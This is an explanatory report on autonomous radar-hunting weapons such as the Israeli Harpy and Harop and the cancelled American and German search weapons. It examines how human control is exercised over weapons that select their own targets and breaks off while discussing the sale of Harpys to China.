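# Autonomous radar-hunting weapons and human control: the record since the 1980s

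## Radar-hunting weapons and the meaning of human control

Radar-hunting weapons, which armed forces call anti-radiation weapons, are missiles and drones that steer towards a radar's radio emissions. Air forces use them against the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles. A pilot usually fires such a missile at one particular radar. Since the 1980s, some armed forces have also owned weapons that fly to an area, search it and attack a radar there with no human decision after launch. The Israeli Harpy drone is the best-known example.

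A weapon that searches in this way meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon because, once activated, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Their draft text uses a similar definition. Much of the discussion concerns artificial intelligence and weapons that nobody has built yet. But radar-hunting drones have existed for about four decades, the early ones without any AI in today's sense, so there is a record of how people authorised and limited weapons that find their own targets.

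### Why radars attract weapons

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echoes that come back from aircraft. Air defences need it because people on the ground have too little time to find a fast jet by eye when it is high up, in cloud or flying at night, let alone to guide a missile to it. The radio waves also reveal the radar's location, because anyone with a suitable receiver can detect them and follow them to their source. The crew can switch the radar off, but then the missile battery cannot detect aircraft.

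Attackers had a strong reason to target radars. Jets flew too high and too fast for the anti-aircraft guns of the Second World War, so defenders paired missiles with radars, which was cheaper than adding fighters. *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, by the journalist Kelsey Atherton for Brookings, recounts that the United States lost more than 200 aircraft to such missiles in Vietnam. American pilots responded with "Wild Weasel" flights, in which one aircraft drew a missile battery's attention so that others could attack it. Atherton traces the radar-hunting drone partly to these flights. A drone could both find and destroy a battery without using a pilot as bait, and it could stay up long enough to search for batteries that nobody had located.

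### What the person knew at launch

A homing munition is a weapon that a person fires at a chosen target, or at a small area that contains it, and that then steers itself for a short time. A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that can circle over an area before it dives on a target. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, separated the two by what the human knows at launch. Whoever fires a homing missile at a radar has decided that this radar should be destroyed. Whoever launches a loitering munition of the Harpy type knows only the area and the target class, meaning the kind of object that the weapon may attack. (Many newer loitering munitions carry a camera and a link to an operator who picks the target, so the name alone does not settle how much control people keep.)

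A loitering weapon such as the Harpy may have no better a sensor than a homing missile such as the American HARM, but it has more time and room to search. Scharre and Horowitz report that the HARM stays in the air for about four and a half minutes and the Harpy for at least 2.7 hours. A crew that fired a HARM without a particular radar in mind would almost certainly waste it. Scharre had earlier made the same point in Just Security about an American missile designed to search for Soviet ships beyond the horizon. He argued that it would have been a homing missile if the navy had had a good way to locate the ships.

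Critics object that many homing missiles also "select" a target, since they switch on their sensors only after launch and home in on whatever matches. Scharre and Horowitz answer with the case of a pilot who fires at an aircraft too distant to see. The missile flies to a point in space before it starts looking, but the pilot has timed and aimed the shot so that only the intended aircraft should be in view. This is a fair answer, but it means that whether a homing missile counts as autonomous depends partly on how crews use it. If someone fires it only in the general direction of a threat, it loses much of what set it apart from an autonomous weapon.

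Experts also disagree about whether a weapon as simple as the Harpy should be called "autonomous". Federico Borsari, writing for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, stresses that it cannot learn or change its own rules, and that a person has chosen the area and the range of radio frequencies in which it will look for a target. Its behaviour therefore stays predictable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law of armed conflict, defines the term more broadly in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It includes any weapon that selects and strikes targets without human intervention, with or without AI, and even mines. The ICRC's definition is more useful for the question of human control, because a user who knows the weapon's rules can predict what kind of thing it will hit, but not which one, where or when.

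### Where people exercise control

Debates about control tend to concentrate on the operator and the weapon during its use, as Ekelhof (2018), in *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control*, observed. People make decisions that shape an attack long before that. There are seven points at which they can exercise control:

1. Design. Engineers decide what the weapon can sense, how it behaves when something fails and whether an operator can communicate with it. Testers check the result in realistic conditions.
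2. Target library. Specialists decide which signals or shapes count as targets.
3. Authorisation. Officials, lawyers and senior commanders decide whether a force may have the weapon at all, and under what rules crews may use it.
4. Area and time. Planners decide where the weapon may search and for how long.
5. Launch. A commander or operator decides to activate it in the circumstances of the day. If the weapon has no communications link, this is the last human decision.
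6. Supervision. An operator watches what the weapon is doing and what it is about to attack.
7. Abort. Someone calls off the attack, or deactivates the weapon.

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Robert Work (2021), US deputy secretary of defence from 2014 to 2017, describes how American forces have relied on the target library and on limits of area and time. Software in the weapons he describes compares a possible target with a library of approved ones, and the weapon attacks only if there is a match. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, in the version that Scharre (2023) annotated, also calls for testing, training and doctrine, and for attacks that stay within the time and area the commander intended.

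The common phrases about a "loop" describe only the later points at which people can exercise control. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. Supervision is sometimes weaker than "on the loop" suggests. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with air defences or similar systems that can run in a supervised automatic mode. They conceded that, because these engagements are so short, the operator may be unable to prevent a wrong shot and only able to stop further ones.

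Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input in earlier phases cannot replace control during use, but Work thinks that careful early input can often make up for the lack of a supervisor. The disagreement is easiest to understand in light of the legal rules that both sides invoke.

### The legal rules, and why radars are a special case

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, matter most here. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions, in Article 57 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, choose their weapons and methods with care, and cancel or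 suspend the attack in certain circumstances. Article 36 (2016), a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, emphasises that these duties fall on human beings. A machine that matches a signal against a library is not applying the law, and the commander who relies on the match is responsible for doing so.

The user of an autonomous weapon cannot judge each strike as it comes. In the ICRC's reading, the attack therefore begins when the user activates the weapon, and the user must judge in advance every strike that anything in the weapon's area could trigger while it is active. This is feasible only within tight limits.

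How tight the limits on a weapon must be depends a great deal on the target. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A military radar, like a tank or a warship, is a military objective by nature, because it is military equipment wherever it stands and whoever is near it. A city bus that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective by use, and only for as long as the use lasts. When the soldiers get off, it is a civilian object again, although it looks exactly as it did before. Someone who launches a search weapon at noon can be reasonably confident that a military radar will still be a lawful kind of target at two o'clock, but not that the bus will be. For this reason the ICRC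 wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature.

The restriction does more for distinction than for proportionality. If a crew parks its radar beside a block of flats, the radar is still a military target, but the expected civilian harm is higher, and the person who launched the weapon two hours earlier may not know. The receiver also can't detect whether a radar is a lawful target. Airports and merchant ships use radars too, so their safety depends on how well the target library separates their signals from military ones, and on where the planners let the weapon search.

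According to the ICRC, armed forces are fairly cautious in how they use autonomous weapons today. They typically use them only against military objectives by nature, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. A radar-hunting drone without a communications link meets the condition on targets, but no supervisor can intervene after launch.

### Approval of each attack, or limits set beforehand

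Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for what autonomous weapons might take away. The idea rests on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without understanding why, is not in control in any substantial sense. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, illustrate the second premise with someone who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on.

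Meaningful human control thus requires people to understand, limit and answer for each use of force, rather than just start the machine. The details are contested. Article 36 lists predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings, timely judgement with some potential to intervene, and accountability. Horowitz and Scharre ask for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and a well-tested weapon used by trained people. They do not require that people be able to call the weapon back. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group of scientists, had demanded that ability in 2014, along with full awareness of the target area, but Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers had lacked both since the invention of the catapult.

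It is also unclear whether the phrase adds anything to the law. Some commentators treat it as a principle for designing and using weapons in compliance with existing rules. Others want a separate requirement that would outlaw a weapon without such control even if it could satisfy distinction and proportionality. One reason they give is that if a weapon malfunctions and strikes the wrong object, which no human chose, there may be no one to hold accountable.

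These disputes reflect two main views of what counts as control. On one view, a person has to approve each attack. Bode and Watts, who catalogued 24 loitering munitions in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), urge states to keep "real-time, direct human assessment of, and control over, specific targeting decisions". Manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as already working this way, with an operator who authorises the strike, follows it over a data link and can call it off. Bode and Watts are still concerned that as sensors do more of the work of finding and identifying targets, over longer distances and times, operators may understand less of what they approve, making their control nominal.

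Article 36 reaches a related position from the structure of the law. It argues that every attack needs its own human legal judgement, so a machine may not move from one attack to another by itself. The organisation accepts that a single attack can include several strikes on several objects, but it worries that governments will stretch "an attack" to cover a whole region for a whole day, making the judgement too general to protect anyone. It also argues that a larger area and a longer time necessarily mean less control when the surroundings are equally complex.

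On the other view, it is enough for people to set limits beforehand on target, place and time. Work holds that a weapon may find and strike its target unsupervised if this results directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack within authorised bounds. Commanders may then choose whether to supervise it. Work's example is an American bomb that releases 40 submunitions over a group of vehicles. Each submunition finds its own vehicle within seconds, so approving every strike would take 40 operators. Work adds that a blanket rule might drive commanders back to unguided weapons that do more harm to civilians. US policy leans the same way. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the policy does not require a human in the loop, although Pentagon officials often cite such a requirement.

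Work's example supports a narrower claim than the one he makes, because the submunitions fall within seconds on vehicles that a person has already picked out. A loitering drone may take hours, which gives a supervisor time to look but also gives the situation time to change. Unreliable communications are a better argument for setting limits in advance. Links fail and enemies jam them, and Atherton notes in the Brookings article that requiring live approval undermines these weapons where they would be most useful. The light-bulb example is also a reason not to rely too much on approval, since an operator who accepts one prompt after another may exercise less judgement than a planner who spent a day choosing a small, empty search area.

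Almost no one objects to limits set in advance. Bode and Watts want them in addition to live approval. The ICRC would permit autonomous weapons against military objectives by nature, within limits of area, duration and scale, but it also asks for effective supervision and a way to deactivate the weapon. Article 36 (2024) wants to ban systems that target people directly and to control the rest through a mix of prohibitions and duties. People disagree about whether limits are enough on their own, which is easiest to believe for radars. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz describes a newer possibility, in which a drone flies to an area and runs each image through an AI classifier until it finds a Russian tank. A tank is also a military objective by nature. But an image classifier can learn other shapes, and the ICRC warns that a weapon meant for utility trucks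 taken over by soldiers could strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

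## American and German search weapons abandoned by the 1990s

The Harpy stayed in service, but three comparable weapons from the United States and West Germany were abandoned by the end of 1994. The US Navy put an anti-ship version of its Tomahawk cruise missile aboard ships and submarines in the early 1980s and withdrew it in 1994. The US Air Force spent a decade developing an anti-radar drone called Tacit Rainbow, which the secretary of defence cancelled in December 1990. The German firm Dornier worked on a similar drone until 1994, when the project ended without a usable weapon.

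The evidence suggests that the two drones were abandoned because of cost, bad engineering and the end of the Cold War. A common explanation for all three cases is that officers did not trust weapons that picked their own targets, and there is some support for this in the case of the Tomahawk. If distrust did explain all three, they would be evidence that armed forces choose to limit autonomy even without a treaty.

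### The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile

The anti-ship Tomahawk used its own radar to look for Soviet warships rather than hunting for radars. It is relevant here because Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) calls it the first operational weapon that could search for a target and attack it with nobody able to intervene.

The missile's range was much longer than that of the firing ship's sensors, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find the enemy first. Work writes that the crew then fired along a bearing, with an estimate of the range, and that if the missile detected nothing at the end of that flight, it began a search pattern over the whole area the target could have reached at top speed since launch.

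After half an hour, a ship making 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its last known position, a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour the circle is four times as large. The commander therefore knew roughly where an enemy ship had been, but not where it would be when the missile arrived or what other ships would be nearby.

Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". One reason was that it could not reliably tell a warship from a merchant ship, and the wider it searched, the more likely it was to encounter a merchant ship. McGrath thought commanders might have accepted this risk in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but were unlikely to get approval to fire in anything less. He also worried about wasting missiles, because they were expensive, a ship carried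 only a few, and one that found no target was lost. When Scharre asked what he would most want in a future missile, McGrath chose a data link over autonomy, so that the crew could update the missile on the target's position.

This is a fairly specific kind of distrust. McGrath complained that the crew's information would be out of date and that the missile was too crude to make up for it. The Navy had no general objection to weapons that chose their own targets, and it accepted one against the same enemy where there was almost nothing else for it to hit. In 1979 it had fielded CAPTOR, a mine anchored in deep water that listened for submarines and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile one, without anyone approving the attack. Work rates the risk of a mistake as extremely low, because there were no civilian objects under the sea, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines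 knew where the minefields were. CAPTOR remained in service through the 1980s and 1990s.

McGrath was one officer speaking more than two decades later, and he was explaining why crews were reluctant to fire the missile, which may not be why the Navy retired it. The date suggests another reason. By 1994 the Soviet Union no longer existed, so the Navy had lost both the fleet it had bought the missile to sink and the one kind of war in which McGrath thought its risks acceptable. According to Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*, the Navy had the missiles converted for attacks on land, which suggests that it had found a better use for them.

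For years afterwards the Navy relied on the Harpoon, an anti-ship missile with a range of only 67 nautical miles. Its later long-range missile, the LRASM, can fly up to 500. According to the manufacturer's description, quoted in *Army of None*, the LRASM has a data link and finds a "predefined target" among other ships. These features address both of McGrath's complaints, though this does not prove that his complaints led to them.

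### Tacit Rainbow

Radar crews could defeat an ordinary anti-radiation missile by briefly switching off their radar. Tacit Rainbow was supposed to wait for them to switch it back on. A B-52 bomber's crew would program it with a search area and the types of radar to look for, then release it. The missile, a little over eight feet long, would fly to the area, circle and attack any radar that matched. According to a 1987 Air Force description quoted in The National Interest's *Tacit Rainbow*, if its target shut down, the missile would go back to circling and search for that radar or another one. It could supposedly stay in the air for 80 minutes.

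As with the Harpy, the people who launched Tacit Rainbow would have known only the area and the target class. The risk of finding nothing to hit mattered less than it did for the anti-ship missile, because if enemy crews kept their radars off for fear of Tacit Rainbow, American aircraft could still pass.

Singh's *Unmanned and Intelligent* describes Axillary, a 1973 American project for cheap drones that would circle over an area and dive on any transmitting radar. "We don't want a man in the loop," said the Air Force's director of reconnaissance and electronic warfare. He wanted a one-way weapon because bringing a drone home took people and logistics. The Pentagon shelved Axillary because of tight budgets and a shift towards more complex anti-radar systems.

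Tacit Rainbow began in secret in 1980. In 1981 the Air Force gave the aircraft maker Northrop a development contract with a target cost of about $111 million and a deadline of July 1983. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Acquisition of the Tacit Rainbow Anti-Radiation Missile System* (1991) found that the Air Force had started full-scale development before clearly defining what the missile needed to do. The services did not issue a joint statement of requirements until 1985, and nobody had prepared an independent cost estimate. Because the programme was secret, the board that normally reviewed major weapons did not review it, and the auditors concluded that this had let the Air Force bypass the usual rules. In 1986 the Air Force capped the government's share of development costs at $372.2 million. Northrop passed the cap in early 1989 and had to pay for the rest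 itself.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Paisley Halted Experts’ Attempt to Kill Missile* (1988), weapons specialists at the Navy's China Lake laboratory recommended in 1985 that the Pentagon end Northrop's contract, but Melvyn Paisley, a senior Navy official, overruled them. Northrop had adapted a general-purpose unmanned aircraft to attack radars, and the resulting missile had trouble turning. The seeker, the device that detects a radar and guides the missile to it, also had technical problems. Navy sources told the newspaper that the price of each missile had risen from $30,000 to $300,000.

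The scientists' recommendation is good evidence about motives. They were among the country's leading experts on anti-radiation missiles and were hostile to the project, but their objection was to Northrop, and they wanted the Navy to invite new bids for the same weapon.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, reported in *Electronic Warfare* (1991) that the missile had proved unreliable and that the Air Force had planned to start production without first making sure it worked. The missile failed to hit its target in more than half of 16 flight tests because of guidance failures and other faults. Only two of the last ten flights succeeded.

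By then the programme had also lost customers. In December 1988 the Pentagon let the Air Force drop out of a ground-launched version it was developing with the Army, and in April 1989 it let the Navy drop out of the air-launched one. GAO's *Defense Acquisition Programs* (1989) attributes both decisions to budgets. It also shows that the Pentagon was still interested in weapons of this type. In 1988 the secretary of defence had ordered an evaluation of the Harpy, and the Air Force was testing Seek Spinner, an American drone that Congress had revived after the Pentagon dropped it in 1984. Air Force and Army officials objected that neither could be launched from an aircraft or from the Army's existing launcher, which suggests that their main worry was not that the weapons would choose their own targets.

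(Some accounts say that the United States spent $4 billion on Tacit Rainbow. That was the estimated cost of developing and buying the whole system up to 2000, most of which the Pentagon never spent.)

### The Dornier anti-radar drone

The United States and West Germany began work on a drone of this kind in the early 1980s, and Dornier developed it for the German air force. Aeronaut.media describes it as an early attempt at an autonomous anti-radar loitering munition. Crews would have launched it from a truck carrying up to 18 drones in containers. It had a small propeller engine and could fly for about three hours. It was also meant to look like a larger aircraft on enemy radar, so that air defences would waste missiles on it.

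Before launch, the crew would have loaded the characteristics of the drone's target radars. In flight, its seeker would scan the radio bands for a match within a defined area. The commander would have known no more about the particular radar it would attack than the crew of a B-52 with Tacit Rainbow.

Dornier and its successor company never produced a workable seeker. The design called for one receiver that could cover every radar in the target catalogue, and without it the drone could not find targets. The Cold War ended while they were still developing it, which removed the Soviet-led air defences the drone was meant to attack and much of the reason to keep funding it. The project closed in 1994.

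There is less evidence about the German drone than about Tacit Rainbow, which two sets of government auditors examined. It does not show which of the two reasons mattered more, or whether a richer or more frightened government would have continued until the seeker worked. Nothing in it suggests that German officers had a working drone and declined to use it.

### Restraint or ordinary procurement failure

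The two drones failed before any commander had to decide whether to trust them in war. Such failures were common at the time. GAO's *Tactical Missile Acquisitions* (1991) found that all 12 missile programmes it reviewed had fallen behind schedule and that cost estimates for nine had risen by at least 20 percent.

Weapons under close human control were cancelled too. Stars and Stripes (1991) reported that the Army had ended its FOG-M missile in December 1990, the same month as Tacit Rainbow, after development costs tripled. A gunner steered the FOG-M using pictures sent back along a fibre-optic cable. In January 1991 Dick Cheney, the secretary of defence, cancelled the A-12, a crewed naval attack plane. The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy Cancels Contract for Attack Planes* reported his complaint that nobody could tell him how much more it would cost. In 1994 the Pentagon cancelled another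 Northrop missile, a cruise missile called TSSAM. GAO's *Missile Development* lists development difficulties and a rising price per missile as the reasons.

If nearly every missile programme was late and over budget, lateness and cost cannot fully explain why the Pentagon cancelled Tacit Rainbow and kept others. The test results and the Navy's departure explain more. The documented problems were enough to end the programme on their own. Some officials may also have disliked the idea of an autonomous missile and privately welcomed the cancellation, but an audit of contracts and schedules would not necessarily show that.

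A later American weapon, LOCAAS, may be a better example of restraint. The Pentagon developed this small search weapon after the Gulf War of 1991 to find mobile missile launchers that fired and then moved. It could fly as far as 70 miles and search an area of 62 square miles for anything that matched its target library. Work says that it passed its tests, but that Pentagon leaders refused to field it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas and longer searches. A data link would have reduced the risk, but it would have made the weapon more expensive and given the enemy something to attack. Work has an interest in this story, which he tells to show that the Pentagon is careful, and *Army of None* says only that LOCAAS was cancelled during development. If his account is right, Pentagon leaders rejected a working weapon out of restraint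 about autonomy.

The anti-ship Tomahawk lies somewhere between LOCAAS and the drones. The Navy fielded it and kept it for over a decade, so any restraint was in the reluctance to fire it. According to McGrath, that reluctance was strongest in a crisis or limited conflict, when sinking a merchant ship would have been a disaster, and might have given way in a full-scale war.

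## The Israeli Harpy: authorised for one class of target

While the American and German projects were failing, Israel built a radar-hunting drone that it could put into service and sell abroad. State-owned Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) first tested the Harpy in 1989, and at least four other countries have since acquired it. The original version has no operator after launch, so its users depend mainly on a preset limit that restricts its attacks to radars.

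### Origins and buyers

The Harpy grew out of Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017). Israel had great success against air defences in that war by using decoy drones with radar-hunting missiles. Decoys give a crew a reason to switch on its radar, and the missiles can then follow the signal. A drone already waiting overhead can attack as soon as the radar comes on, which removes the need to time a missile launch. The design was at least partly South African. In the late 1980s Kentron sold IAI its plans for a loitering drone, and IAI developed the Harpy from them.

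*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users of the Harpy besides Israel. IAI had little competition because the United States, Germany and Britain all cancelled their own projects. SIPRI says controversy over autonomous targeting was a key reason for those cancellations, along with cost and technical trouble. The records of Tacit Rainbow and the Dornier drone do not support giving controversy that much weight. SIPRI's explanation better fits LOCAAS, the project it singles out.

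In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz found only one loitering munition in service that chose its own targets, the Harpy. In 2017, SIPRI counted four, all Israeli, but its count included weapons that can also run under an operator's control.

### Who decides what during a mission

The table follows a mission in which nobody intervenes after launch. It combines the accounts by SIPRI and by Watts and Bode with the human roles set out at the start of this report.

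| Stage | Decision | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mission | Which radar signals count as targets | Specialists who compile the target library |
| Before the mission | Where the drone may search, and which targets have priority | Planners |
| Launch | Whether to begin the search in today's circumstances | Commander |
| Search | Whether a signal matches the library | Drone |
| Search | Which radar to attack if several match | Drone, by the planners' priorities |
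| Attack | Whether to continue the dive | Drone, by whether the radar is still transmitting |
| End of flight | What to do if no priority target has appeared | Drone, by instructions loaded before launch |

People make all their decisions before the drone launches, and specialists may have finished the library months earlier. The planners don't need to know where any particular radar is. IAI advertises this as an advantage, saying a crew can launch the Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

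Watts and Bode explain that the Harpy breaks off an attack by itself when the radar shuts down, then goes back to circling. IAI lists this among the drone's features as an ability to abort, a term that can mislead. The function saves the drone for another attack but does not protect people who live next to a radar that keeps transmitting.

Later versions may give people more of a role. Watts and Bode mention a data link that IAI developed to let an operator designate targets remotely. SIPRI says the Harpy NG, a longer-range version that IAI showed in 2016, can run either with an operator in the loop or autonomously. But IAI's current brochure, *HARPY* (2025), describes a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and mentions no operator. A buyer's own rules might still require an operator, but those rules are rarely public.

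### What the limit to radars achieves

The Harpy's hardware and target library both limit what it can attack. Its receiver detects only radio transmissions, so the drone cannot pick out a person, a house or a lorry as its target, however planners program it. The target library narrows the possible targets from anything that transmits to particular military radars. This second limit is more prone to error because it depends on the information that specialists put into the library.

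Comparing the Harpy with a British missile, the Dual-Mode Brimstone, shows how much the hardware limit helps. SIPRI says the Brimstone can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles. It reportedly uses software to analyse detailed radar images and reject buses, cars and buildings. If that software fails, the missile may hit a bus. The Harpy doesn't need such software because it homes in on radar signals, which buses do not transmit.

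A radar signal also carries some information about what the target is doing. An abandoned or switched-off radar emits no signal. A military radar that is transmitting is probably helping to defend airspace at that moment, which is why destroying it is useful to the attacker. An image of a parked tank carries much less of this information, because the tank may be broken down or its crew may have left.

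None of this helps with anything that leaves the signal unchanged, such as civilians near the radar. If a missile battery moves to a schoolyard after the Harpy is launched, its radar transmits as before. An operator watching through a camera might call off the attack or wait for the battery to move again. With a Harpy, operators can protect the school only by choosing a search area away from it before launch.

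The wider situation can also change while the drone is searching. The two sides may agree a ceasefire, or the attacker's own troops may capture the battery and switch on the radar to test it. The attacker may also cancel the air raid that the Harpy was supposed to protect, and destroying the radar would then bring much less military advantage to weigh against any civilian harm. A commander who could contact the drone would recall it in all of these cases.

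The library itself may also contain mistakes. A specialist might record an airport radar's signal as that of a military one, or overlook that a neutral neighbour has bought the same radar as the enemy. The drone cannot catch such a mistake because it checks signals against the library, and every other drone with the same library will make the same mistake. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, considers this one of the main dangers of autonomous weapons. A fault shared by a whole fleet can cause many wrong attacks at once, whereas a tired or careless operator makes one bad decision at a time.

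A single Harpy can make only one wrong attack, because it destroys itself when it strikes. Scharre's worst case is a weapon that keeps firing at the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. The Harpy equivalent would be a large salvo launched with a faulty target library.

Accuracy does not solve these problems. Supporters of autonomous weapons often say that they are more precise, while the ICRC (2021) replies that they are less precise because the user makes a more general decision about what to hit. Both claims can be true of the Harpy, which may strike the middle of an antenna every time even though the person who launched it could not have said which antenna it would hit.

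### How the risk grows with search time

In the Brookings article, Atherton compares these loitering munitions to airborne mines. Both are explosives that someone places in an environment and that go off when their sensors detect certain characteristics. The main difference is that a mine can stay dangerous for decades, while a drone runs out of fuel. Limited endurance is therefore part of the case for the drone's safety, although manufacturers advertise longer endurance as an improvement.

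A simple model shows how much it matters. Suppose that in a given search area, an emitter that the drone should not attack turns up on average once every 50 hours, or at a rate of 0.02 an hour. (The rate is purely illustrative.) To complete a search without meeting one, the drone has to get through the first minute without meeting one, then the second, and so on. The chances for each minute multiply together, and over T hours they come to e^(−0.02T). So the chance of meeting at least one such emitter is:

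1 − e^(−0.02T)

The probability is 0.1% for a search of three minutes, about the time a homing missile might spend in the air. It rises to about 5% for 2.7 hours, the figure that Scharre and Horowitz give for the Harpy, and to 16% for nine hours, the endurance that SIPRI reports for the newer Harpy NG. The increase comes entirely from the longer search, since the emitters are equally common and the weapon recognises them equally well in all three cases.

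The Harpy does not necessarily attack every emitter it meets. If the library correctly rejects 19 out of 20 of these emitters, the effective rate falls to 0.001 an hour and the nine-hour risk to 0.9%. A library with errors this rare can therefore offset the added risk of a long search. But it gives no protection if the only emitter in the area is one that somebody listed wrongly.

The drone may also find a proper target first, which ends the search. If it attacks whatever it meets first, the library rejects none of the wrong emitters, and proper targets turn up every two hours on average, the chance that it hits a wrong emitter within nine hours is about 4% rather than 16%. The risk is therefore greater in an area with few enemy radars, because the drone is likely to search for longer and be exposed to more of the other transmitters there. An officer might wrongly assume that a launch into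 such an area would at worst waste a drone.

If a force launches a dozen drones to search separate areas for the full nine hours, the chance that at least one meets an emitter it should not attack rises to 88%.

The model assumes that the rate stays constant, which probably understates the risk of long searches. Planners can check an area just before launch, so they know most about the first few minutes. After that, ships move, batteries relocate and armies advance, and the check becomes less relevant. But planners can reduce the rate as well as the search time. If emitters are evenly spread, halving the search area has the same effect as halving the time.

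Scharre makes the same argument without the arithmetic. The damage an autonomous system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long a person takes to correct it when it goes wrong. With a supervised weapon, that delay may be a few seconds. Nobody can correct a Harpy without a data link, so the delay lasts until the drone hits something or comes down. The ICRC found that most autonomous weapons operate autonomously only for short periods and that many are fixed in place, whereas the Harpy is mobile and operates autonomously for longer.

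### Whether anyone has used it autonomously in war

It is unclear whether the Harpy has ever attacked a real enemy radar on its own. Bode and Watts say in a footnote that they could not establish whether systems of this type have been fielded in an autonomous mode. Their catalogue records combat use of the Harop, the Harpy's successor, but not of the Harpy.

The manufacturer, IAI, implies otherwise. It advertises "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" and more than 40 years of operational experience, but names no war, date or target. Both claims are weak evidence. The brochure dates from 2025, so the operational experience would have to have begun before 1985, more than four years before the first test. The combat claim also appears word for word in IAI's *HAROP* (2025), the brochure for the other drone, which is known to have been used in combat.

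The ICRC lists "loitering weapons with autonomous modes used against radars" among autonomous weapons already in use. That may mean that someone has used an autonomous mode, or only that armed forces have weapons that offer one. Militaries have reasons to keep quiet about how they attack air defences, so the Harpy may have seen combat without any public record.

This doubt affects what anyone can conclude from the Harpy's long service. If armies have launched hundreds of them in war and hit only military radars, that would be good evidence that a narrow target class works as a safeguard. If they have only fired them on test ranges, where the organisers control what transmits, the decades in service provide almost no evidence about the risks from wrongly listed emitters or radars next to schools. The case for the Harpy's safety rests mostly on its predictable design, and even Borsari, in the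 CEPA article, accepts that some risk of harm to bystanders remains.

### Why the Harop has an operator

IAI began developing the Harop in the late 1990s and showed it publicly in 2009. It resembles the Harpy and uses similar launchers, but carries cameras and has a two-way data link. According to Watts and Bode, an operator directs it to the target area, picks a target from the video and authorises the attack. SIPRI says the operator in this mode can call off an attack until a few seconds before impact, and then send the drone back to circling or order it to destroy itself.

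IAI gives a reason for the Harop's operator in its list of selling points: "Man-in-the-loop attack, avoiding collateral damage". This is marketing, and it does not explain why the same company still sells the Harpy without an operator. A better explanation is that the Harop attacks a wider range of targets. The brochure lists tanks, command posts, supply depots and uncrewed boats as well as air defences. Most of these can avoid transmitting, so a radio receiver would not find them. A camera can, but a person or software then has to interpret the picture, and software of the late 1990s was poor at that.

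The legal problem is also harder, since a supply depot may look like a civilian warehouse. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, reportedly with an operator in the loop. According to SIPRI, one of the six targets was a bus full of volunteers. An Armenian spokesman cited by Watts and Bode said seven of them died. A bus becomes a military objective, if at all, only through how it is used, so someone has to judge who is on board. It is unclear whether the operator could do that from the video.

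The Harop is therefore no more restricted than the Harpy, even though an operator supervises it. The unsupervised Harpy can attack only a short list of targets, far fewer than the Harop. Azerbaijan used the Harop again in 2020, and India used it in 2025.

Buyers of the Harop may have wanted an operator too. There is no direct evidence of this, but SIPRI reports a case from South Korea. The firm DODAAM designed a sentry gun, the Super aEgis II, to detect, warn and shoot people by itself. No treaty required human control, but prospective customers worried that the gun would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM added a mode in which a person must enter a password and then give the order to fire, and it says that all its customers use that mode.

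Sources disagree about whether the Harop can also attack without an operator. IAI presents it as a weapon with a human in the loop. SIPRI says that it has a fully autonomous mode as well, which seems to be reserved for attacks on air defences. Watts and Bode quote analysts who say that it homes in on radars by itself, but the only sensors they list for it are cameras. An autonomous mode would have an obvious use if an enemy jammed the data link. (IAI advertises immunity to jamming of satellite navigation, which is a different problem.)

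An outsider could not settle the question by looking at the drone. The ICRC warns that many remote-controlled weapons can already find and track targets by themselves, and would need only new software, or even a new doctrine, to attack them autonomously.

### The dispute over China's Harpys

Israel sold Harpys to China in 1994 for about $55 million, and the sale caused a crisis with the United States a decade later. Western intelligence first identified the drones in Chinese service during a 2004 exercise near the Taiwan Strait, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Reports*. That year China sent some back to Israel for work that Israel described as maintenance but American officials believed was an upgrade.

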